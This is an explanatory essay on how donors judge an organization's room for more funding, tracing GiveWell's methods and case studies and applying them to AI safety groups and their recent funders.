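# Room for more funding in AI safety organizations: how donors judge whether a funding gap is real

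## What does it mean to have room for more funding?

An organization's room for more funding is the amount of money it could use nearly as effectively as usual, beyond what it has and expects to receive. The concept distinguishes whether an organization does good work from whether another gift would lead to more of it, two questions that donors easily confuse. GiveWell, a nonprofit that researches charities and recommends some to donors, began pressing health charities on the second question in 2009. The question also applies to AI safety groups, which study the dangers of advanced AI or campaign for rules to contain them.

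Suppose an AI safety group that spends $2 million a year receives an unplanned $500,000 donation in December. The group might expand its work by hiring two researchers and renting more computing power. It might leave the money in the bank. Or a foundation that was about to renew a $1 million grant might notice the group's healthier finances and give only $500,000, so that the donation in effect saves the foundation money and adds nothing to the group's budget. These outcomes look much alike from outside, because in each case the group thanks the donor and publishes the research it already had under way. To tell which is likely, the donor has to read the group's accounts and its plans for next year.

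### The terms and the basic equation

The $500,000 is a marginal donation, meaning one added to everything the organization would receive anyway. What it achieves depends on the organization's other money. Expected income is what the organization will probably receive from others during the period, including grants under review. Unrestricted funds can be spent on anything within its mission, while restricted funds are tied to a purpose or a period. Reserves are unrestricted money it holds but does not yet need for current spending. Runway is the number of months it could operate on the money it has if no more came in. The invented group, with $800,000 in the bank and spending of $2 million a year, has a runway of a little under five months.

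A funding gap is then a subtraction, always over a stated period:

funding gap = useful spending − money in hand − expected income

Say the group could usefully spend $2.6 million next year, holds its $800,000 and expects $1.4 million. Its gap is $400,000, and a gift of $500,000 would overshoot by $100,000. (This lets the bank balance fall to zero, which no prudent manager would do, so in practice some of the $800,000 is not really available.)

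The group may have a wish list that adds up to $4 million, but if its one research manager can train only two newcomers a year, most of that spending would not be useful next year. The group is limited by its absorptive capacity, which is how fast an organization can turn extra money into more work without a large loss of quality. The bottleneck is the input whose shortage limits the work, in this case the manager's time.

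Expected income is also uncertain. Suppose $1.1 million of the $1.4 million is firm and the remaining $300,000 is the expected value of a $600,000 application with an even chance of success. If the application succeeds, the gap is $100,000, and if it fails, the gap is $700,000. The donor's $500,000 would then fill $100,000 of the gap in the first case and $500,000 in the second, or $300,000 on average. That is less than the $400,000 it would fill based on the single income estimate. A group with one large application pending has two possible gaps, so a donor who can wait for the decision may do better to wait.

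Room for more funding also depends on how far returns may fall before the room is considered used up. Returns usually fall as a budget grows, so an organization's past average overstates what the next dollar will do. The EA Forum's *Room for more funding*, an entry on a discussion site for people who try to give as effectively as possible, treats the cut-off as a matter of definition. GiveWell (2021) counts only opportunities that meet a chosen level of cost-effectiveness, measured in multiples of giving cash to poor households. Its example has $5 million of malaria medication in Chad and $5 million in Burkina Faso, both at eight times the value of cash, plus $20 million of cash transfers in Nigeria. A cut-off of eight leaves room for $10 million, and lowering it to one raises the total to $30 million. GiveWell adjusts its cut-off according to how much money it expects to have. Two people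 can therefore honestly state different gaps for the same organization, and a donor needs to know which cut-off was used to interpret either figure.

### Why a request does not settle the question

A charity's request for money is nearly worthless as evidence that it has room for more funding, because charities ask whether or not they have room. GiveWell reports that it almost never comes across a charity whose representatives say they have enough. Asking charities directly whether they have room is of limited help, because the answers tend to be vague and to match what the charity thinks the questioner wants to hear, according to GiveWell's *Going deeper on “room for more funding”*.

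Great need also does not guarantee room for more funding. After the 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan, GiveWell concluded that the relief effort as a whole had no room for more funding, because the Japanese government could pay for the best recovery possible. GiveWell could not reach a firm view on the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, where the need was dire but many of the worst obstacles were logistical, and more money would not obviously have removed them.

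GiveWell first set out the problem in December 2009, in *An essential question that no one is asking charities*. It argued that a record of cheap, proven success was not reason enough to give, and that donors should also ask, "What will you do with more funds than you're currently expecting?" One example was the Aravind Eye Care System, which restores sight through surgery at very low cost. Aravind said that its surgery did not need donations, because paying patients covered the free operations. Gifts went to other programs, such as spectacles and free food. Few charities are so frank, and they have an incentive not to be, since a charity does best by advertising its most attractive program long after that program has stopped needing money. A fundraising consultant quoted in GiveWell's *Room for more funding and fungibility* (2010) recommended something close to this as good practice. He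 said that if a charity already plans to spend a certain amount on a program, it may as well make that program the focus of its appeal.

Smile Train is the case that GiveWell worked through in most detail. The charity pays surgeons in developing countries to repair cleft lips and palates, and its charts put the price at $250 a surgery, suggesting that another $250 buys another operation. GiveWell's *Smile Train* compared the charts with the charity's tax filing. Smile Train had spent about $85 million and claimed 90,000 to 95,000 surgeries, or roughly $900 each, and less than half of the spending paid for surgeries directly. About $23.6 million went on free materials about clefts. Smile Train also gave grants to cleft organizations, including a few that flew in surgeons from abroad, which the charts presented as too expensive. GiveWell's author had asked in 2006 why the charity did not simply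 buy more $250 surgeries. The answer was that doctors were in short supply and Smile Train was already paying for as many as it could.

A donor who knew the charity objected in the comments. Training, equipment and travel are part of what a surgery costs, she wrote, and the more Smile Train raises, the more children it helps. She has a point about the costs, so the $900 average is weak evidence of what the next dollar would do. Better evidence is that Smile Train offered large unrestricted grants to Operation Smile, a rival it had earlier accused of inventing tens of thousands of surgeries. GiveWell later noted that Smile Train's president had also conceded to a newspaper that some countries, such as Somalia and Haiti, had too few surgeons to meet the need. That concession covers only some countries, so GiveWell's conclusion remains an outsider's inference. Still, it is hard to see why Smile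 Train would offer money to a competitor it distrusted if it could buy more operations at $250 each.

### Why earmarking is not the answer

A donor who suspects all this may earmark her gift, restricting it to the program she likes. This doesn't guarantee that the program gets more money, because money is fungible, meaning one dollar can replace another. Suppose the invented group puts $900,000 of unrestricted money into research and the rest into conferences, and the donor restricts her $500,000 to research. The group can book her gift under research and move $500,000 of its own money from research to conferences without violating the restriction. The research budget is still $900,000, and she has in effect paid for conferences.

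The restriction guarantees a larger program budget only when the gift exceeds the unrestricted money already in the program. Suppose the gift is $500,000 and research has $200,000 in unrestricted money, with restricted grants paying for everything else. The group could then move no more than $200,000 out of research, so the research budget would have to rise by at least $300,000. In general, the guaranteed increase is the gift minus the program's unrestricted money, or zero if that is negative. A guaranteed increase helps only if the program can use the money, and Smile Train's surgery program apparently could not.

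GiveWell's *“Room for more funding” continued* (2009) examined the accounts of major international charities, found that most had a sizable amount of money they could move freely, and guessed that donors' restrictions rarely change how a charity spends. The philosopher Toby Ord replied that this assumes charities always shuffle funds to suit their own priorities. He thought perhaps half of them would spend more on whatever donors earmark, even when they could undo the donors' choice, though he had no first-hand knowledge of such charities. GiveWell answered that a large charity has no incentive to do this for a small donor, since it gets nearly all the fundraising benefit from spending just enough on a program to advertise it credibly.

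Neither side had data on how charities behave. Earmarking is somewhat more likely to make a difference in AI safety, because many of the groups are small. A gift of $500,000 is a quarter of the invented group's budget but would be a tiny share of a large aid agency's. But a restriction also limits the choices of the people who know the work best. GiveWell's rule of thumb was to find an organization whose existing priorities the donor is comfortable with, and to give without restriction. Large foundations can mostly avoid the problem, since they give enough at once to decide which projects go ahead.

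### What AI safety groups buy, and who pays

AI safety groups spend most of their money on people's time. Technical groups employ researchers who test AI systems for dangerous behavior or look for ways to keep them under control, and they rent computing power for the experiments. Advocacy groups pay staff to draft legislation, brief officials and lobby. Others run courses, fellowships and conferences that bring newcomers into the field. Some groups do several of these things. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), for example, describes money for both research and field-building. Salaries and computing power can both require large sums, and Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, encouraged groups to plan bigger budgets for each in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026). Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million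 to Resolution, a new organization for alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). According to *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, that budget includes a small sum for Resolution to grant to others.

Giving to AI safety is growing very fast. Coefficient Giving, funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. The other figures below come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated November 1.

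| Funder | What it is | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker for Moskovitz and Tuna, and for other donors | $351M | over $1B |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit funder | $30M | up to $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund based in the UK and Sweden | no figure | $100M |
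| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant rounds, long paid for by the investor Jaan Tallinn | $35M | $64M |
| Lightcone Commons | Shared grant rounds, launched in 2026 | $0 | $45M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Fast multi-donor fund | about $15M | about $40M |

Several of these figures are rough. Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is $409 million because it counts a wider set of grants. The OpenAI Foundation had published no list of its AI grants by November, so its $250 million is an estimate. Longview's $200 million comes from a recruitment page it has since taken down, and Macroscopic's total covers areas outside AI. The funders also overlap, since Moskovitz is paying for nearly half of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round and part of Lightcone's first round. Even so, total funding is clearly rising. With the smaller funders included, and some double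 counting, the list adds up to a little over $500 million for 2025 and about $1.85 billion for 2026.

Most of this growth has come from funders who were already there. In July, an earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* remarked that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had been in the field for a long time and that few new funders had joined. That may soon change. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Roughly half the staff take part in the company's donation-matching scheme (Olson, 2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*). Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares, about $75 billion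 at the listing valuation, into a public benefit fund. As of October, the fund still needed a shareholder vote after the listing (Gamboa, 2026, *Anthropic expands AI support for nonprofits as it files to sell shares*).

Nobody knows how much of this money will reach AI safety groups, or when. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. One widely cited estimate puts the new philanthropic money from Anthropic and OpenAI at $370 billion, or close to $40 billion a year if donors spend a tenth of it annually, but that covers every cause, including malaria and animal welfare. When Smith (2026) asked Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, how large his organization might become, he said "we have basically no idea" (*Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*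 argues that money can also sit unspent for lack of people to vet proposals. The wealth could also shrink before it is donated. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely a drop of around 80% in the leading AI companies' valuations or revenue was within two years. One respondent relayed an AI model's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher.

On November 30, Coefficient Giving announced $3.5 billion in further commitments to GiveWell's recommendations. Reid (2026) explained in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* that Coefficient Giving and Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation are spending faster now partly because they expect much more money from other donors later. In AI safety, Coefficient Giving argues that a dollar today is worth more to organizations than a dollar in two years because they need time to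 hire and plan.

For a donor deciding this December, all of this counts as expected income. If an Anthropic employee has told the invented group that she hopes to give $400,000 once her shares are free of restrictions, counting her gift would close the gap in the group's budget. But the two researchers need contracts before then, and the group cannot safely sign them when she has only said she hopes to give.

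## How does GiveWell estimate a charity's funding gap?

GiveWell estimates a charity's funding gap by finding out what the charity would do with more money, then subtracting the funds it already has or will probably receive from the cost of those plans. GiveWell has changed this method several times, often because an earlier version had gone wrong. It published its estimates and then reported what happened to the money, so outsiders can check how accurate the estimates were.

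### The early checks

GiveWell at first relied on three checks, which it described in *Some simple ways to check “room for more funding”*. It studied whole organizations, looking closely at activities that made up at least half the budget, because a gift to one program may end up paying for another. It also looked for patterns in the accounts and asked charities what they would do with more money.

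GiveWell checked charities' accounts for steady growth in spending, which suggested that a charity was still expanding. Large assets relative to the budget suggested that it was accumulating money it could not use, while very small assets suggested that it might be unstable. These checks raised serious doubts about Smile Train and the Carter Center, but they cannot show how much more money a charity could use. An AI safety group that doubled its spending last year and has four months of runway would pass them whether it could use another $50,000 or another $5 million.

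Asking charities about their plans did not give GiveWell a figure for the funding gap. Its first grant application asked what "a significant increase in funding" would allow a charity to do, and few of the answers helped. One problem is that the question doesn't specify an amount, so a charity can list everything it would like to do.

### Scenario analysis

In late 2009 GiveWell began asking charities for a scenario analysis, which describes what they would do at each of several levels of total unrestricted funding. GiveWell asked about the total because a donor cannot trace her own dollars through a charity's accounts, but a year later she can compare its income with its activities.

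VillageReach, which worked to get vaccines and other supplies to health centers in Mozambique, was then GiveWell's top-rated charity. It gave what GiveWell considered an ideal answer to the question of how it would use more funding. According to GiveWell's *VillageReach’s answer to the “room for more funding” question*, VillageReach had enough money to expand into either Cabo Delgado province or part of neighboring Niassa. Another $400,000 would let it do both over the next year, and a further $1.2 million would pay for the rest of the three-year project. Beyond that, it would expand into more provinces at a cost of about $1 million a year. If VillageReach raised more than $2.5 million within the year, GiveWell would probably stop recommending it.

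VillageReach had first sent a memo giving the minimum it needed to keep operating. GiveWell remarked that funders often ask whether an organization is stable but rarely ask how much more it could use productively. The two questions can lead to opposite conclusions. The invented AI safety group from the previous section spends $2 million a year, holds $800,000 and expects another $1.4 million, so it has $200,000 more than it needs to maintain its current spending. It has a $400,000 gap only if it increases its spending to $2.6 million.

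VillageReach's forecast was about right on the amount of money but wrong on much else. In 2010 VillageReach received about $2 million in unrestricted money, a little over half of it because of GiveWell. The total was enough for even its most ambitious plan for the year. But most of the money arrived unexpectedly in December, so the expansion outside Cabo Delgado was 6 to 12 months late, as GiveWell's *Your dollars at work* reported in early 2011. The project still needed $3.6 million, or $1.4 million after income from other sources. In 2009 GiveWell had estimated VillageReach's room for more funding at several million dollars over six years.

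In October 2011 GiveWell saw no short-term room for more funding at VillageReach, but by March 2012 it saw room for $1.5 million that year. Between those dates, other funders had failed to pay the health workers who delivered the vaccines, and deliveries in two provinces stopped for several months. VillageReach decided to step in with its own money when that happened. It now expected roughly twice the original costs and cut its plan from eight provinces to four. GiveWell attributed the gap's return mostly to the passage of time, since the total projected cost had not changed much. That makes sense if half as many provinces each cost about twice as much. A donor who looked only at the size of the gap would have missed that each dollar now bought roughly half of what VillageReach had promised.

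Scenario analysis takes a lot of time for both the evaluator and the charity, so GiveWell used it only for groups it already thought highly promising. (It put similar questions to an AI safety group in 2011.)

### A charity that could not spend its money

The Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which buys insecticide-treated bed nets for people in poor countries, replaced VillageReach at the top of GiveWell's list in late 2011. Over the next two years, donors gave AMF $10.6 million on GiveWell's advice. AMF spent about $1 million of this on a distribution in Malawi but could not reach an agreement large enough to use most of the rest. GiveWell stopped recommending AMF in November 2013, as it explained in *Change in Against Malaria Foundation recommendation status (room-for-more-funding-related)*.

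Plenty of people still needed nets, but AMF had difficulty because the extra money had changed the kind of deal it had to make. Its largest distribution before the recommendation involved 270,000 nets and a nonprofit partner. It now had money for about four million nets, which meant negotiating with national governments. Those governments could turn to much larger funders that could supply all or most of a country's nets. AMF also wanted unusually detailed data on where the nets went, and it generally offered to pay only for the nets, leaving others to cover shipping and monitoring.

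AMF disagreed that it lacked room for more funding. It said it could distribute every net it could afford if it were willing to tolerate high rates of theft, and that it was waiting out of duty to its donors. Giving What We Can kept AMF on its own list, but thought the disagreement with GiveWell was smaller than it looked (*Why we continue to recommend the Against Malaria Foundation*, 2013). AMF's defense reflects well on its character, but it doesn't answer GiveWell's point. If a charity will only spend money under conditions that its partners won't accept, another donation will go unspent.

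GiveWell also thought that a much larger sum, perhaps $30 million to $40 million, might have made AMF's task easier by letting it supply a whole country on its own. The few million dollars that GiveWell's donors were likely to give would only have increased the number of deals AMF had to find. A charity can therefore have no room for more funding at one budget but have room at a higher one, which a single figure for the gap doesn't show. For example, an AI safety group whose only unmet need is a $3 million computing cluster might have no use for another $300,000 but a very good use for the full amount.

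GiveWell stood by its original recommendation but admitted that in 2011 it had not foreseen how much its donors' money would change AMF's work. By 2012 it had noticed the risk and judged it fairly minor. An organization's record is weak evidence of how it will perform at a larger scale, so a recommendation that brings in several times its old budget can make that record out of date.

In 2014 AMF committed about $8.4 million to new distributions, and GiveWell recommended it again. AMF now listed possible projects worth $36 million, but GiveWell based its target on AMF's 2014 commitments. AMF still had $6.8 million available, so another $10 million would give it $16.8 million, twice those commitments, and another $25 million would give it nearly four times those commitments. In *Our updated top charities*, GiveWell considered two to four times a reasonable stretch and chose the low end, $10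 million. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, had already promised half of that.

### The 2015 system

Until 2015, GiveWell usually gave a single figure for a charity's room for more funding. That year Good Ventures was ready to give much more, and a single figure was no longer enough to decide how to divide the money. A charity might need its first million dollars to keep a program running, while its twentieth million might fund a project that would probably never happen. GiveWell's *Our updated top charities for giving season 2015* (2015) therefore split each charity's room for more funding into parts.

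Capacity-relevant funding especially affects how a charity develops as an organization. It can pay for fundraisers, let a charity learn to work in a new country, or prevent cuts that would limit its later growth. GiveWell cited the early funding for GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households. That funding helped GiveDirectly grow from a few hundred thousand dollars a year to more than $10 million.

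An incentive gap is the minimum amount GiveWell wanted each top charity to receive as a result of being recommended. In 2015, it was $1 million. GiveWell set this minimum to give other charities a reason to try to meet its standards.

An execution gap is money that lets a charity do more of its existing program, without much benefit beyond that. GiveWell divided execution gaps into three levels:

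- Level 1 ends at the amount that gives the charity about a 50% chance of having enough money for the year's work.
- Level 2 ends at the amount that raises the chance to about 80%.
- Level 3 ends at the amount that raises it to about 95%.

These percentages also show how likely the charity is to need a particular dollar. Let *U* be the extra money the charity could use in the coming year, which nobody knows in advance, and let *x* be the extra money it receives. If *U* is no more than *x*, the charity has enough. If *U* is more than *x*, it needs the next dollar. So:

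chance that the charity needs the next dollar = 1 − chance that *U* ≤ *x*

GiveWell's *Our updated top charities for giving season 2016* (2016) defined each level by the chance that its last dollar would find a use that year, which is 50% for Level 1, 20% for Level 2 and 5% for Level 3. Most dollars fall between these boundaries. If the chance starts near 100% and falls steadily within each level, the average dollar has about a 75% chance of being used in Level 1, 35% in Level 2 and 12.5% in Level 3.

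AMF again provides the clearest example. In November 2015 it was negotiating five deals in four countries, worth $70.4 million, which it could pursue only if it had the money in hand. It held $18.5 million, and GiveWell expected it to receive another $1.6 million by the end of January from donors who did not follow GiveWell's advice:

$70.4 million − $18.5 million − $1.6 million = $50.3 million

GiveWell classed the first $6.5 million of the Against Malaria Foundation's funding gap as capacity-relevant because the foundation would use it to expand into a fifth country with a fifth partner. The next $43.8 million was the Level 1 gap. Levels 2 and 3 added $24 million each, bringing the total to about $98 million.

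AMF would probably have used about $49 million of that $98 million, or half, within the year. This estimate applies the averages above and counts the capacity-relevant money in Level 1, which gives about $38 million from Level 1, $8 million from Level 2 and $3 million from Level 3. Even this may be too high, since AMF had signed no new distribution agreements in 2015. AMF would have kept the unused money for later, so a donor would not have lost it, but another charity might have used it sooner. GiveWell called its recommendation a good but risky bet.

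### Why GiveWell ranked gaps and not charities

In 2015, leaving aside room for more funding, GiveWell ranked AMF and Deworm the World joint first, the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative (SCI) third and GiveDirectly fourth. Deworm the World helps governments treat schoolchildren for parasitic worms, and SCI also supports deworming. GiveWell estimated that AMF and Deworm the World did about ten times as much good per dollar as cash transfers, and SCI about five times as much. A donor following this ranking alone would have given everything to AMF and Deworm the World until they could take no more.

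GiveWell's table of gaps leads to a different recommendation. The last column below is a rough calculation that multiplies each charity's cost-effectiveness by the average chance it would need the money that year.

| Priority | Charity | Type of gap | Size | Good Ventures' share | Value × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deworm the World | Capacity-relevant | $7.6M | $7.6M | |
| 1 | AMF | Capacity-relevant | $6.5M | $6.5M | |
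| 1 | GiveDirectly | Incentive | $1.0M | $1.0M | |
| 1 | SCI | Incentive | $1.0M | $1.0M | |
| 2 | GiveDirectly | Capacity-relevant | $8.8M | $8.8M | |
| 2 | Deworm the World | Level 2 | $3.2M | $3.2M | 3.5 |
| 2 | AMF | Level 1 | $43.8M | $16.3M | 7.5 |
| 3 | SCI | Level 1 | $4.9M | $0 | 3.8 |
| 3 | AMF | Level 2 | $24.0M | $0 | 3.5 |
| 4 | Deworm the World | Level 3 | $8.2M | $0 | 1.3 |
| 4 | AMF | Level 3 | $24.0M | $0 | 1.3 |
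| 4 | SCI | Level 2 | $11.6M | $0 | 1.8 |
| 5 | GiveDirectly | Level 1 | $24.8M | $0 | 0.8 |
| 5 | SCI | Level 3 | $8.8M | $0 | 0.6 |
| 6 | GiveDirectly | Level 2 | $20.9M | $0 | 0.4 |
| 7 | GiveDirectly | Level 3 | $28.6M | $0 | 0.1 |

GiveWell explained its ranking of funding gaps in words, but multiplying the good each program does per dollar by the chance that the charity will need the money gives almost the same order. SCI's Level 1 gap ties with AMF's Level 2 gap because AMF's program does about twice as much good per dollar, but SCI is about twice as likely to need the money. The only exception to GiveWell's order is Deworm the World's Level 2 gap, which GiveWell thought might also be capacity-relevant. The calculation undervalues the later levels because it treats money left over at the end of the year as worthless.

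The table also shows how one donor's gift can change the best choice for others. Good Ventures' $44.4 million filled Deworm the World's most urgent funding gaps, so the charity fell from joint first to third in the ranking for other donors. AMF still needed $27.5 million to complete Level 1. GiveWell expected other donors to give about $15 million by the end of January, too little to fill that gap, so it advised them to give to AMF.

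In 2016 GiveWell split some levels of its funding gaps into smaller pieces because it expected returns to fall within a level. GiveWell (2018) broke gaps down by country and compared each with a baseline program that gives preventive malaria drugs to young children. It rated that program at 8.8 times the value of cash. GiveWell said it had no model it trusted for how returns fall within a gap.

In the 2018 exercise, GiveWell's estimates also conflicted with a charity's own priorities. Sightsavers, another deworming charity, gave high priority to Guinea-Bissau, where GiveWell estimated its work would be 2.4 times as cost-effective as cash transfers, and low priority to part of Cameroon, where the estimate was 15.4 times. GiveWell followed Sightsavers' priorities because its own country estimates depended on very uncertain figures for how heavily people were infected, and because it thought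 the charity might know things that its model left out.

By 2019, GiveWell was estimating each gap over three years and giving it its own cost-effectiveness figure. It generally did not count money that would extend a program's runway beyond three years. GiveWell's *Top Charities' Room for More Funding* (2019) listed a $36 million gap for the malaria drugs, rated 17 times as cost-effective as cash transfers, and a gap of over $450 million for GiveDirectly, rated equal to cash transfers. GiveDirectly's gap was the largest on the list but among the lowest priorities.

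### How accurate were the estimates?

GiveWell's 2015 estimate of AMF's room for more funding underestimated the charity's ability to make deals and overestimated the need for nets. In early 2016 AMF signed agreements for two distributions worth $37 million, and GiveWell decided that its earlier worry about deals no longer applied. It still lowered its estimate of AMF's room for more funding because further research had reduced its estimate of the worldwide shortage of nets, according to GiveWell's *Mid-year update to top charity recommendations* (2016) and a staff member's reply beneath it.

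GiveWell also tested whether AMF's money replaced other funders' money by looking at five distributions that AMF had considered but not funded. Most went ahead later than they would have with AMF's help, by more than a year on average, and people probably went without nets in the meantime. Five cases is a small sample, and these distributions may differ from those AMF funded. Still, few donors check what happened to projects a charity did not fund, and an AI safety donor could do the same with a group's rejected proposals.

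GiveWell overestimated SCI's room for more funding by $1.5 million because SCI had understated how much it would receive from other sources in 2016. That is about a quarter of the $5.9 million in SCI's incentive and Level 1 gaps combined. Separately, Imperial College, which housed SCI, misallocated a GiveWell grant of about $333,000. Nobody noticed until eight months later, when GiveWell asked why the money was missing from SCI's revenue. GiveWell would have found neither error if it had looked only at SCI's program.

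Expected income has also been the least reliable part of GiveWell's forecasts for itself. In 2021, GiveWell aimed to direct $1 billion a year by 2025. It imagined about $500 million of this coming from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and $450 million from everyone else. GiveWell (2023) cut its best guess for 2025 to between $400 million and $800 million. Its forecasts for 2023 and 2024 both proved too high.

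GiveWell's median forecast for its 2023 fundraising was $581 million, and it estimated a 90% chance of raising at least $416 million. It raised $355 million, according to *GiveWell raised less than its 10th percentile forecast in 2023*. Much of the shortfall came from Open Philanthropy, which had tentatively planned to give $250 million but gave $100 million. Other donors also gave $255 million, less than the median forecast of $330 million. In 2024, other donors gave $307 million against a median forecast of $421 million, according to Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025).

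Other donors' gifts in 2024 thus fell 27% short of the forecast. If the invented AI safety group's income also falls 27% short of the $1.4 million it expects, the group will receive about $380,000 less than planned, and its gap will be about $780,000, nearly twice the $400,000 it announced. GiveWell had a full-time research staff and years of data on its donors. A small advocacy group's forecast will probably be no more accurate, so a donor should ask the group to estimate its gap under low, middle and high income.

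### The present approach: a moving threshold

GiveWell now sets its cost-effectiveness threshold at the level where it expects to have enough money to fund every opportunity it finds that meets it. Suppose it finds $500 million of programs at least eight times as cost-effective as its benchmark, cash transfers, and another $250 million of programs between six and eight times as cost-effective. It would set the threshold at eight if it expected to have $500 million, and at six if it expected to have $750 million. When GiveWell values the cash transfers, it counts only the recipients' extra consumption, not any gains in health or to the wider economy.

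In early 2026 GiveWell cut the threshold from eight to six. It estimated in *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) that this might add about $90 million in grants that year. Its research team had grown from 38 to 79 people in two years, so it was also finding more to fund. GiveWell directed $427 million in 2025 and expected to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026, a year later than it had once hoped (GiveWell, 2026).

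If GiveWell's forecast is right, it will fund everything above its threshold of six times the benchmark with or without one more donation. The extra donation is therefore worth about six times the benchmark, even if GiveWell records it as going to a program rated at fifteen. GiveWell also says that needs far exceed what it expects to raise, which is consistent with the forecast because great needs remain below the threshold. If donations fall short of the forecast, as they did in 2023 and 2024, programs above the threshold will go unfunded too.

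Coefficient Giving's commitments show how fast the forecast can change. In December 2025 it promised $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026. In July 2026 it raised this to $1 billion, warning that the future funding it was counting on might never arrive (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). An estimate of GiveWell's gap based on the December figure would have had its largest term wrong within seven months.

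Coefficient Giving chose the July amount partly by comparing thresholds. If GiveWell's threshold is higher than its own, Coefficient Giving can do more good by moving money to GiveWell until the two are equal. It halved its own threshold for global health, to what it estimated was roughly 4.5 in GiveWell's units, while GiveWell's was still six. The conversion between the two scales is uncertain. In December 2025, after comparing a new sample of grants and reviewing how much of GiveWell's benefit came through health, Coefficient Giving revised it by 44% in GiveWell's favor. It said this revision affected its decision more than GiveWell's fundraising shortfall did. So a funder's estimate of how much room remains can change by nearly half when it measures the same programs differently.

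### Are the large gaps real?

Ben Hoffman, a former GiveWell employee, doubts that charities can have large funding gaps at the prices they advertise. In *A drowning child is hard to find*, he started with the roughly 10 million people who die each year of infectious, maternal, neonatal and nutritional diseases. Preventing all of those deaths at $5,000 each would cost $50 billion a year, and he thought the true opportunity was much smaller. Halving malaria deaths at that price would cost only $1.55 billion a year, which the Gates Foundation could afford almost indefinitely.

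Hoffman concluded that either the big foundations are hoarding money while millions die, or they know that cheap ways to save lives are much scarcer than the advertised prices imply. He thought that in either case small donors should not try to fill the gap. Donors who trust the foundations can give to them directly, and those who do not trust them have no reason to believe their account of what is left to fund.

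In a comment on the post, Alexander Gordon-Brown pointed out that $50 billion is a yearly cost, while a foundation's endowment can be spent only once. The Gates Foundation was giving a few billion dollars a year. He also argued that costs would rise once the easiest cases had been treated, so preventing all 10 million deaths would cost more than $50 billion. Hoffman replied that this supported his own argument, because it meant few of the deaths could be prevented at $5,000 each.

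Hoffman is right that donors should not assume the next life will cost what the average one did, but it does not follow that their money has nowhere useful to go. The best reply is from Jeff Kaufman (jefftk, 2019). *There's Lots More To Do* argues that $5,000 per life is far too low a price at which to stop giving, and suggests something nearer $100,000 for donors in rich countries. Kaufman adds that giving $1,000 to each of the world's poorest billion people would take $1 trillion, and that they can do far more with the money than he can. A funding gap that is small at a very demanding cut-off therefore becomes enormous at a lower one.

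GiveWell's annual grantmaking is on course to more than double in 2026, while its cost-effectiveness threshold has fallen by a quarter. If good opportunities were about to run out, the threshold should have fallen further. This is only partial evidence, because GiveWell estimates the value of its own grants and cuts in foreign aid had opened new funding gaps. Growth to $1 billion also doesn't show whether enough good opportunities would remain at $50 billion.

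Hoffman's second complaint concerns funders more than charities. In *GiveWell*, an earlier series of posts, he argued that holding money is as much a funding decision as making a grant. GiveWell was asking charities to show that they could use money soon, while Good Ventures kept billions of dollars for future opportunities that nobody had described. He wanted funders to estimate the value of their own next dollar and compare it with the value of a charity's next dollar. GiveWell has a rule for passing on its own surplus, and in global health, Coefficient Giving now does much of what Hoffman asked for by comparing thresholds. That comparison requires measuring both sides in a common unit of benefit, such as a year of healthy life.

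## Does the method work for research and advocacy groups?

GiveWell's method only partly works for AI safety groups. Donors can ask them the same questions about cash, plans and expected income that GiveWell asks a health charity. But donors can seldom put a dollar figure on what a research or advocacy group achieves, so it is much harder to tell when more money is no longer worth giving. The first time GiveWell tried to assess such a group, it could ask the questions but had trouble judging the value of further donations.

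### GiveWell's interview with the Singularity Institute

The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was one of the first organizations to work on the dangers of advanced AI. GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) reports that readers had asked several times what GiveWell thought of donating to it. In February 2011, GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray, who ran the institute's fellowship program, and a few others.

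The institute spent about $500,000 a year. Four salaries accounted for $226,000 of that, and the fellowship program cost about $15,000 a month. Over the previous year it had taken in $500,000 to $700,000, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. When Karnofsky asked whether substantially more money would lead to substantially more work, the answer was that the institute had no immediate plans for more funding. It liked to keep a small surplus in case it met someone worth hiring, and it was thinking about better premises. A proposed panel to assess research on subjects such as nutrition did need money, but might not end up as part of the institute. A team to build a safe AI could one day cost several million dollars a year. (MIRI budgeted about $4.8 million for 2019.)

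So the institute had no gap for a new donor to fill, but it would have had one without its existing donors. If Thiel had stopped giving, its income would have fallen to between $250,000 and $450,000, less than it spent. Karnofsky believed the institute was not yet asking GiveWell to recommend it to new donors, and he wondered whether to call it, in stock-market terms, a "hold" (existing donors should keep giving, but new ones shouldn't start) or a "sell" (no one should give). A group's accounts and plans can show that it isn't a "buy," but choosing between "hold" and "sell" requires judging its work.

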